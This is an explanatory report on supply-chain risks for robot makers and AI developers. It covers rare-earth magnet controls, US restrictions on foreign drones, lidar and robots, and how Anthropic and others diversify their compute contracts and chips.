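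For a robot maker, this reach into other countries matters more than the five extra elements. If a Japanese magnet factory uses dysprosium from China, the October rules could make its exports depend on a Chinese licence, which would make it less useful as a second supplier. The same rules could also make Chinese batteries harder to replace. Korean and Japanese companies can supply the cells, but many of those cells use Chinese graphite in the anode, the electrode that stores lithium when the battery charges. Musk said in April 2025 that Tesla had brought lithium and cathode production in-house but still had to work out what to do about the anode.

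China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the Ministry of Commerce extended it to January 10, 2027. The US suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same day, so each government still has something to bargain with. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six suspended notices, which do not include the April 2025 licence requirement. That requirement has stayed in force throughout, so even permanently suspending the October controls would leave dysprosium and terbium under licence.

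### Mines, stockpiles and new motors

The largest American response is from MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass rare earth mine and has a magnet factory in Texas. In July 2025 it agreed with the Department of Defense to build a second factory, which it expected to start up in 2028 and which would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. The Australian company Lynas has begun to fill the gap in heavy rare earths. It separated its first dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025, though in small amounts.

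Ten thousand tonnes would be less than 5% of current world production, but it is a lot for today's robot industry. At 4.5 kilograms per robot, it would be enough for 2.2 million humanoids. Robot makers would have to share it with car makers, electronics companies and the Pentagon, which helped pay for the plant.

Stockpiles can help sooner. The US government has planned a $12 billion reserve of critical materials for civilian industry, which 3DTested says would last about 60 days. That is about a third of the six-month wait the Shanghai lawyer predicted. A reserve of metal or oxide would also help a robot maker only if a factory outside China could turn it into magnets.

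A robot maker could do better by keeping its own stock of finished magnets. At an assumed price of $100 a kilogram, a year's supply for 10,000 robots would cost $4.5 million, less than 1% of what the robots would cost to build, using Counterpoint's figure. The main risk is that the magnets will no longer fit. Each motor needs magnets of a particular shape, so a company that changes its motors every year could be left with stock it can't use.

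Using motors without rare earths would remove the problem, but this is hard to do in robots. In September 2026 Tesla showed such a motor for its Cybercab, a self-driving car, and Elon Musk said the car kept the same range. Analysts in *Elon Musk says Tesla has a rare-earth-free motor. Should China be worried?* (2026) doubted that the motor would weaken China's position much, because the technology is hard to scale up and many other industries need the minerals. A car also has far more room for a bigger motor than a robot's elbow does.

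Magnets that contain neodymium but no heavy rare earths are a more realistic option. Honda put them in a hybrid car in 2016. A robot maker that used them would have to keep its motors cooler, perhaps by limiting how long the robot can lift heavy loads. But it could avoid the April 2025 licence requirement and buy from plants that have no dysprosium. It could switch well before 2028 if its robots can tolerate the loss of performance.

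### Robot output in China and the United States

China makes most humanoid robots by every count, but the totals for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects three of the counts. *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) gives IDC's count, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest, from a Chinese industry committee.

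| Who counted | What they counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | World | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | China | More than 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | China | More than 40,000, or 97% of the world total |

Some of the difference probably comes from what counts as a humanoid, for example whether it can have wheels instead of legs. The Chinese industry bodies also have a reason to prefer large numbers. The shares may conflict less than they appear to, because TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the share by manufacturer, and IDC's 77.9% could be lower because it leaves out robots that Chinese companies sold abroad.

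If China's share is 97%, only about 1,200 robots came from the rest of the world in six months, even by the highest count. The best available figure for the United States alone is older and rough. The website Live in the Future puts American shipments at "a few hundred units or fewer", and cites the research firm Omdia for a 2025 world total of about 15,000. AgiBot, the Chinese market leader, shipped 5,168 that year.

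Unit counts exaggerate China's lead in one respect, because they treat a $13,500 Unitree G1 the same as an Optimus that costs over $60,000 to build. But making thousands of simple robots also gives a company's suppliers a reason to invest in machines and lower their prices, a reason American suppliers mostly lack. In July, the Federal Communications Commission announced a plan to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids, which TrendForce (2026) links to China's lead.

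Tesla's plans would greatly change these numbers. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company had started early production by October and had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year. Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, and to begin shipping to customers in 2027. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes a second factory under construction in Texas, with a planned capacity of 10 million robots a year.

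At 4.5 kilograms per robot, Tesla's California line would need up to 4,500 tonnes of magnets a year, nearly half of what MP Materials plans to make for all its customers. The Texas factory would need 45,000 tonnes. On Musk's schedule, the California line would reach full speed around the end of 2027, before MP's new plant opened. Musk's 2025 forecast was far too optimistic, so Tesla may have more time to find magnets than his schedule suggests.

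## Restrictions on foreign-made vehicles, drones, lidar and robots

A robot maker that has secured its magnets and motors may still be unable to sell the finished robot in the United States. Unlike export controls, device restrictions limit what domestic buyers can purchase. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) blocks a new Chinese robot, an American warehouse that wanted it has to buy a more expensive one or do without.

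American device restrictions have four main triggers, and one product can set off several of them.

| Trigger | What matters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Place of manufacture | Where the device and its parts come from | FCC listings of drones and robots |
| Ownership of the maker | Who controls the company, wherever its factory is | Connected-vehicle rule; Pentagon list of Chinese military companies |
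| Origin of the software | Who wrote the code | Connected-vehicle rule |
| Identity of the buyer | Whether a government agency or its contractor is buying | Pentagon list; bills on federal purchases of robots |

### Cars and drones

Almost every new car has a cellular, satellite or Wi-Fi link, which makes it a "connected vehicle" under a Commerce Department rule of January 2025. From model year 2027, the rule bans software for those links and for automated driving if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Dealers already sell 2027 models, so the software ban now applies. The rule does not restrict lidar hardware, as WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief* reported when the rule was still a draft.

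A bill in Congress, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, would go further by banning the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, along with some of their components (Akin, *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*, 2026). The Senate commerce committee approved the bill on July 22 (ASA, *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act*, 2026).

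The FCC's Covered List contains equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC will not authorise listed equipment, which keeps it off the American market. For years the list mainly covered equipment from particular companies, such as Huawei. On December 22, 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, regardless of which company produced them.

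That ban proved too broad, and within two weeks the FCC exempted drones the Pentagon had already vetted and drones with enough American content, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) recounts. Both exemptions now last until January 1, 2028. In June the FCC also exempted toy drones, according to Shepardson's *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (2026).

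Drone models that the FCC had authorised before the listing could stay on sale, but an October 2025 order lets the agency stop imports of equipment it has already authorised, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*. In July 2026 the FCC proposed blocking imports of previously authorised drones and video equipment from nine companies, as sUAS News' *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban* (2026) explains. Days later it tentatively decided to ban imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones, including models that fly in swarms or carry infrared sensors. ChinaTechNews' *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026) adds that DJI, the world's largest drone maker, has been challenging the December ban in court since February.

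### Lidar

The Pentagon first listed Hesai, a large Chinese lidar maker, as a "Chinese military company" in January 2024. It removed Hesai from the list that October, then relisted it. The evidence included an article suggesting that Hesai was linked to a group that China founded to supply its military with electronics, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). In July 2025, a district court found the evidence sufficient to support the listing.

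In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling because the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process. But the court left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the procedure. Before deciding again, the Pentagon must show Hesai its unclassified evidence and give the company time to reply (肖, 2026, *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*).

The listing prevents the Pentagon from buying from Hesai. From 2027, contractors also cannot supply the Pentagon with certain products that include a listed company's goods, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best-Value Awards* (2026). A private company with no military customers can still buy Hesai's sensors.

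The SAFE LiDAR Act would bar new purchases of Chinese lidar after three years and give operators of critical infrastructure five years to replace what they have, according to Claims Journal's *Bill Seeks Phase-Out of Chinese Sensors in Self-Driving Cars* (2025). The bill has support from both parties but has been in committee since December 2025. A June 2026 amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary extend the deadline by 180 days at a time if there were too few alternatives.

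### Robots

On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List. The entry covers networked robots that move along the ground and weigh more than 4.4 pounds, so it includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots, delivery robots and most robot vacuums. It leaves out fixed factory arms, medical devices and connected vehicles.

A robot is exempt from the listing only if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that components from allied countries do not count towards this threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the test also accepts products that are commercially available off the shelf. In federal purchasing law, this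 term means goods already on sale to the public in large quantities, so a maker could hardly rely on this provision for a model it has not yet launched.

Car makers had more than a year to prepare for the software ban and more than four years for the hardware ban, but robot makers had no time to prepare. An interagency body sent its finding to the FCC on July 27, and the listing took effect the next day. The FCC (2026) says it must carry out such findings and cannot add equipment on its own initiative, so lobbying the FCC would have done little good. The listing also covered robots already in a warehouse if the FCC had not yet authorised the model.

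Makers of foreign robots can apply to the Department of War for a "conditional approval" until January 1, 2028. They must disclose their suppliers and owners and commit to moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, floor space and investment. The Swedish company Husqvarna received the first approval, for four robot-mower platforms, about six weeks after the listing, according to Davis (2026), in *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company*. The process can therefore be quick, at least for a company from a friendly country.

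The listing does not stop federal agencies from buying the robots that the government considers an unacceptable risk, but bills in Congress would. In July the House passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer would cover all federal agencies and more kinds of ground robot.

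Tariffs could affect the factory arms that the FCC left out. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232, the law behind the 25% chip tariff. The investigation can lead to a tariff, a quota or no action. The think tank FDD (2025) urged BIS to look closely at cheap Chinese robots, but its comment describes Germany and Japan as the traditional suppliers. A tariff on every country's robots would therefore fall mostly on allies.

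### Choosing a lidar for a 2028 delivery robot

Suppose a company in Ohio plans to launch a pavement delivery robot in early 2028. The figures here are invented. The parts other than the lidar cost $5,000, including $3,800 for American components. The company can buy a Chinese lidar for $500, or one made in Thailand or the United States for $1,500.

| Lidar | Cost of all parts | American share | 2028 test (over 65%) | 2029 test (over 75%) |
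|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, $500 | $5,500 | 69% | Pass | Fail |
| Thai-made, $1,500 | $6,500 | 58% | Fail | Fail |
| US-made, $1,500 | $6,500 | 82% | Pass | Pass |

Both sensors count as foreign, but the Thai-made one costs more, so it fails the test that the Chinese one passes. It would fail even if it had an American brand. A company that chose it would have to apply for conditional approval before the robot went on sale.

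The Chinese lidar is the cheapest way to launch in 2028, but the company may have to remove it later. Congress could pass the SAFE LiDAR Act with a shorter deadline, or the FCC could add the lidar's maker to its Covered List, which does not include Hesai. Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise certain devices with "logic-bearing" components (roughly, parts with their own processing) from companies on the list. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the agency has already barred two products because they contained parts from Huawei's chip subsidiary.

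Replacing a robot's lidar takes much longer than the physical swap. Lidars differ in range and in the pattern of points they record, so software trained on one can misjudge distances or miss a kerb when it runs on another. The company has to mount the new lidar, record data with it, and finish adapting the software before it can test whether the robot is safe.

| Step | Months if the company designed for one lidar | Months if it designed for two |
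|---|---|---|
| New mount, wiring and power supply | 3 | 0 |
| New recordings and retraining | 3 | 0 |
| Safety tests | 3 | 2 |
| FCC testing and authorisation | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

If the company makes 100 robots a month and earns $3,000 on each, an 11-month stop would cost it $3.3 million. Using the US-made lidar from the start would cost an extra $1.2 million in the first year. Designing the robot to work with either lidar would cost, say, $300,000 and would reduce the loss from a ban to $1.2 million.

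Let *p* be the chance that a ban takes effect at the end of the first year. The expected cost in millions of dollars is 3.3*p* with the Chinese lidar alone, 0.3 + 1.2*p* with the Chinese lidar and a design that fits either lidar, and 1.2 with the US-made lidar. The company should choose the Chinese lidar alone if *p* is below about 14%, the US-made lidar if *p* is above 75%, and the Chinese lidar with the design that fits either if *p* is between those values.

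The calculation assumes that the company can get American lidars when it needs them, but after a ban, every other robot maker would want them too. The replacement must also be American, because any version the company submits to the FCC in 2029 has to meet the 75% test, and the deadline for conditional approvals will have passed.

Makers of foreign robots that were already on sale in July 2026 have less room to adapt. The FCC has waived its rules so that they can issue software updates until at least January 2029, but the waiver does not cover hardware changes. Nemko, a product-testing company, warns that changing a logic-bearing part makes an old robot a new model, which the FCC will not authorise without a conditional approval. In October the FCC allowed hardware changes to one older product. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports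 that this exception went to Intel for its foreign-made factory robots, and a start-up would be unwise to count on the same treatment.

### Chinese motors, owners and code

An American humanoid robot with Chinese motors can count as foreign. The FCC lists some drone parts separately but not robot motors, though the cost of the motors still counts toward the robot's foreign content. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If they all come from China, the American share is at most 60%, which is too low for the robot to count as American even if it is assembled in California.

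The result changes if the company builds the actuators in Texas around Chinese magnets. The purchasing rules that the FCC borrowed are based on where a company makes each component, and generally not on where the parts inside it come from. The actuators then count as American, although the robot still depends on the magnets, which are the hardest part to get outside China.

A Chinese-owned factory in the United States could be allowed to sell robots there but not connected cars. The robot listing applies "by place of production, not by entity" (FCC, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026). A Chinese company such as Unitree could therefore sell robots freely if it built them in Ohio with enough American parts, while a Japanese company building them in Osaka could not. The connected-vehicle rule bars Chinese-controlled makers from selling connected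 cars in the United States wherever they build them.

The rules also differ on software written in China. If an American car maker's Beijing subsidiary writes the perception software, which identifies pedestrians and other cars, the connected-vehicle rule bans that software starting with model year 2027. The rule exempts software finished before March 17, 2026, as long as no company under Chinese control or jurisdiction alters it afterwards. The exemption quickly loses its value because the team that wrote the software can no longer fix it. The same subsidiary could write the perception software for a delivery robot without making the robot foreign, because the listing defines a foreign robot by its hardware alone. The Department of War asks about the origin of software only when a maker applies for a conditional approval.

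### The security case and its costs

The government mainly worries that somebody could take over a networked robot or use it to spy. Its best evidence is a flaw found in 2026 that, according to Sidley, exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots. The flaw shows that the danger is real, but a careless American company could make the same mistake. It was also a software flaw, and the robot listing does not test software.

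Supporters of the lidar bill make a similar argument about data. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act* (2026) warns that Chinese lidar collects sensitive information about its surroundings. Carrier Management (2025) describes warnings that an enemy could disable the sensors from space during a conflict. These warnings are about what could happen, and the risk depends on how the sensor is connected. A lidar that sends data only to the robot's own computer cannot send a map to the Chinese government unless that computer also sends data out.

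The argument about dependence has stronger evidence. China showed in April 2025 that it would withhold magnets in a trade dispute, and it could do the same with robots, spare parts or software updates. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) puts China's share of the world market for humanoids at about 85%. A country that relied on Chinese robots in its warehouses would struggle to replace them in a crisis.

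Restrictions reduce that dependence only if American companies can build the robots instead. FAI's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* argues that a protected market will finally let them compete. Kangyuxiao Li, a Morningstar analyst quoted by Chan, agrees that the ban protects American developers from price competition but does not expect it to slow China much. IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that some critics think the real motive is to protect American companies.

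This protection raises prices for buyers. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that an Optimus robot would cost almost three times as much without Chinese parts. The ban also slows deployment, because almost no robots met its conditions when it began, according to Davis. An American start-up that relies on Chinese actuators needs the same approval as a Chinese rival, so the listing can hurt some of the companies it is supposed to protect. The Fox News opinion article *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen* supports limits on Chinese humanoids but warns that Chinese motors and magnets still lack competitive alternatives.

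Having fewer robots in use also means less training data, because developers train robot software partly on recordings of robots at work, including their failures. Simulation replaces these recordings only in part. Testimony in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026) puts China's direct government spending on AI data at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, against about $100 million in the United States. It also describes Chinese warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day just to collect data. The witness was warning about Chinese influence over AI, but the same figures suggest that the United States can't easily absorb the loss of data from having fewer robots.

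The loss of data is probably small so far, because few humanoids work in the United States and buyers can still get models that the FCC authorised before July 2026. The loss will grow as those models age. An American laboratory that trains its software on cheap Chinese robots can buy more of the same ones, but when the maker releases a version with better hands, the Department of War will have to approve it before the laboratory can buy it.

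## How developers outside China spread their hardware risk

A laboratory that relies on one company's robots can be held up when the next model needs government approval. Companies that train large AI models try to avoid depending on one accelerator supplier by buying from several. They call this diversification, but the word can mean having several sellers, several chip designs, or several independent supply chains.

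Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, and runs Claude on chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. But TSMC makes the logic dies for all four companies' chips, and all of these chips need HBM, which nearly always comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Anthropic disclosed this dependence in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, notes that most of the companies making the chips and memory Anthropic relies on are in East Asia.

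To illustrate how much a shared foundry matters, suppose each seller has a 10% chance of failing to deliver in a given year for its own reasons, and there is a 2% chance that a halt at TSMC stops them all.

| Number of sellers | Chance that nothing arrives | Chance that at least one seller fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 35.7% |

Adding a second seller provides most of the protection, and no number of sellers can bring the risk below 2%. Extra sellers also make it more likely that at least one delivery will fail. Each failure is smaller, but the developer benefits only if it can move the work to another seller's chips.

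### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic told investors that its work "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage. They could also use what they learn about its business from its orders to compete with it.

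The cloud companies' investments in Anthropic give them a reason to treat it well, since holding back chips would damage their own stakes. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that some of the money depends on how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns, and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A late delivery could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales and then delay its funding.

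Anthropic's prospectus does not name all of its suppliers. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the amended prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found about $11.6 billion committed to Akamai, a cloud company that the prospectus does not mention.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The largest contracts with published terms differ mainly in who can end them. Most of the figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). SpaceX's come from Forlini, and Lambda's come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

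| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft commits such a breach, or fails to deliver part of the capacity |
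| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice, starting in 2027 |
| Lambda (one part) | $34.9 billion | Not published | Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building |

Press estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from about $540 billion to $800 billion because the October filing left the total blank and journalists added up different parts. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of commitments with $125 billion to $150 billion of extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic signed its contracts on many dates, including with Microsoft in November 2025 and with Amazon in April 2026, but Forlini treats the $417 billion as a single deal from December 31, 2025.

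The gap probably comes from leases that had not started. Their value at the end of June was $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Adding them to Forlini's range gives $863 billion to $888 billion, or $738 billion without the extra TPU capacity. Mowshowitz and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, both give a total of about $800 billion, which is between these two results.

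*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion on November 2, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. The component figures don't add up exactly because they have different dates, but the company's figure is the one to use.

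Even so, the total is a poor guide to how much computing Anthropic will have next year. Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and about half of the total is due after 2030. Some contracts may also never begin. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a partner securing financing, a building or a permit. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion before October 2027.

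### Long commitments and the price of flexibility

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay commitments. If Anthropic spends only $100 billion with Google by the end of the contract, it still owes the other $21.3 billion. The commitment gives Google a reason to build the capacity and gives Anthropic a claim on scarce chips that customers without contracts lack.

Anthropic must pay the three minimums even if its revenue falls. Spread evenly over their terms, they come to about $34 billion a year, half of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Kahn warns that such commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

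A buyer with a take-or-pay contract can still receive less computing capacity than it ordered. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the accelerator capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Anthropic can cancel any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver and avoid paying for it, but it would still lack the chips.

So far, Anthropic seems to have reserved too little computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, about half of its total computing and infrastructure cost. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its long-term contracts. Computing cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the previous quarter.

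A simple rule shows how much a developer should reserve. Let a unit of reserved capacity cost 1 whether or not the developer uses it, and let the same unit cost *s* at short notice. If *q* is the chance that the developer will need the unit, relying on the short-term market costs *qs* on average, so reserving is cheaper when

*q* > 1 / *s*

If short-term capacity costs 50% more than reserved capacity, the developer should reserve every unit it is more than two-thirds likely to need. Anthropic hasn't published the actual premium.

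The rule assumes that short-term capacity is always available, but the seller may take it away. Let *t* be the chance of that, and *v* the value the developer loses by going without. The condition becomes

*q* > 1 / [(1 − *t*)*s* + *tv*]

With *s* = 1.5, *t* = 0.2 and *v* = 3, the threshold falls from 67% to 56%. The risk of losing short-term capacity is therefore a reason to sign more long contracts, even if the short-term price stays the same.

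### The SpaceX contracts

When SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, it gained Colossus, a group of data centres that xAI had begun building to train its model Grok. SpaceX had trouble connecting the first data centre to the others because of delays in the links and mismatched chips (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). It rented the site to Anthropic instead, initially for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic got a large working site much sooner than it could have built one, but it was renting from a competitor.

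*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how the terms of Anthropic's lease changed. In May, Musk described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The earliest date for giving notice had moved from August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May.

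Ninety days isn't long enough to replace the computing capacity with new chips, because an accelerator takes about four months to make even when the factory has a free slot. Anthropic would have to find existing capacity, and most of its conditional contracts begin too late to help.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has argued that SpaceX could use this weakness to cancel the agreements and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports Musk's answer that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, because it would lose revenue if computing became plentiful and cheap. At twice the price, full delivery would cost Anthropic $6.2 billion a month, more than the $5.7 billion a month it earned on average in the third quarter.

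Trying this would be risky for SpaceX because a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic refused the new price, SpaceX would need another tenant for a very large site. It could probably find one in a shortage, so the threat is most credible when leaving would harm Anthropic most.

American developers can avoid most export licences by building data centres at home. When Anthropic announced a TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom, it said nearly all the new capacity would be in the United States. Building there exposes developers to state governments, which can delay construction or the power connection. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a pause on approvals of new data centres. Palihapitiya expects a shortage because newly elected Democratic governors may end tax breaks for data centres and slow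 construction.

### Leasing chips directly

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to depend less on the big cloud providers. Partners find the land, buildings and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips inside them. The rent on the leases is $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Financing from Broadcom and others lets Anthropic do this without paying for all the hardware upfront.

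Anthropic reserves sites early but waits to commit to particular accelerators "until our specific compute needs are more certain". If a new chip is late or disappointing, Anthropic can install a different one, provided the site's power and cooling suit it and a supplier has enough of them.

Direct leasing prevents a cloud company from giving Anthropic's capacity to its own products. It doesn't protect Anthropic from a shortage of TPUs or memory, and it makes Anthropic responsible for matching contracts of different lengths. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic will therefore need three more generations of leased chips for those sites, or someone else to take over the power.

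### Moving a model from one chip to another

Having several chip designs is useful only if the same model can run on all of them. The difficult part of moving a model to another chip is the software that does the calculations, since copying the weights is easy.

Engineers first have to translate the model's operations for the new chip. Much of a model's speed comes from kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on one kind of chip. Kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, do not run on TPUs or Trainium chips. A compiler can produce a working version, but engineers usually have to rewrite the most important kernels by hand to make it fast.

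Developers who use both Nvidia chips and Google TPUs also have to divide a model differently for each. Nvidia's 72-chip rack lets every chip exchange data quickly with every other. Google arranges thousands of TPUs in a grid, with each chip linked directly to its neighbours, so a division that suits the rack may leave TPUs waiting for data from the far side of the grid. The number of chips a model needs also depends on how much memory each chip has.

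Developers then need to check the model's answers on each type of chip, because chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, and a tiny difference can change the model's next word. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One was in the compiler for Google's TPUs and sometimes made Claude choose a wrong word. It was hard to find because it appeared only in some configurations.

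Laboratories rarely publish what it costs to port a model to a new chip, but a hypothetical example shows why the developer's size matters. Suppose the port takes 60 engineers one year, at $1 million each, and the new chip does the same work for 20% less. The port pays for itself in a year if the developer moves work that would have cost $300 million on the old chip. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every three days in the third quarter. The port would never make sense for a start-up that spends $20 million a year.

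Poorly tuned software can cancel the saving. If it makes the new chip a quarter slower than expected, the developer needs a third more chip time, and the work costs about 7% more than on the old chip. A laboratory may still pay the extra to have a second source of chips.

Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips and in which cloud. It told investors that building the layer took years of significant investment. The layer can redirect customers' requests fairly easily because each request is a separate job. A large training run is harder to move because thousands of chips have to work in sync, so if fast and slow chips are mixed, the fast ones sit idle while they wait for the slow ones. Engineers can save a run and restart it on a different chip design, but only after preparing and testing the training software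 on that design.

Anthropic would have limited options if it lost a major supplier. Downing reports that less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most went to research and development. Anthropic can move customer serving and small research experiments to other suppliers, but its largest training runs are much harder to move. It calls Amazon's AWS its primary training partner in a funding statement on the website of the investor GIC.

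### Chips that OpenAI and Google design

OpenAI has larger contracts with fewer sellers than Anthropic does. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, together three-quarters of the total. It also counts $671.5 billion of Anthropic contracts, including $441.7 billion that is non-cancellable. Anthropic's own total is higher.

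AIStockWire marks none of OpenAI's contracts as non-cancellable, but some may be. OpenAI has no public filing like Anthropic's, and most of its cancellation terms are secret. Rival companies can estimate Anthropic's fixed costs year by year but have to guess at OpenAI's.

OpenAI is also designing its own accelerator. In October 2025 it and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of these chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. If the chip works well, OpenAI will depend less on Nvidia's prices and on Nvidia's decisions about which customers to supply first. It will depend more on Broadcom, and it takes on the risk that its own design is late or slow. Reuters reported earlier that year that OpenAI planned to have TSMC make the chip, so OpenAI would still depend on the same foundry as Nvidia.

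Designing a chip makes financial sense only if the developer needs a large number of them. If the design and its software cost $500 million, they add $5,000 to the cost of each chip when spread over 100,000 chips, but only $250 when spread over two million. OpenAI probably needs enough chips to justify the expense, but it has to pay for the design before it knows how well the chip will run its models.

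Fortune (2025) describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as all building their own chips to hedge against Nvidia's dominance. Google has used its TPUs in its own data centres since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them, so its engineers have had years to adapt the software. It can rent TPUs to other companies, which spreads the design cost over more chips. Anthropic is one of the largest of these customers, so in a shortage Google has to choose between supplying its own models and supplying a company in which it has invested heavily.

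Google's own chips have not given it enough capacity. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing and can end the contract on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google and Anthropic thus rent from the same competitor, and they could end up competing for capacity if SpaceX had to choose between them.

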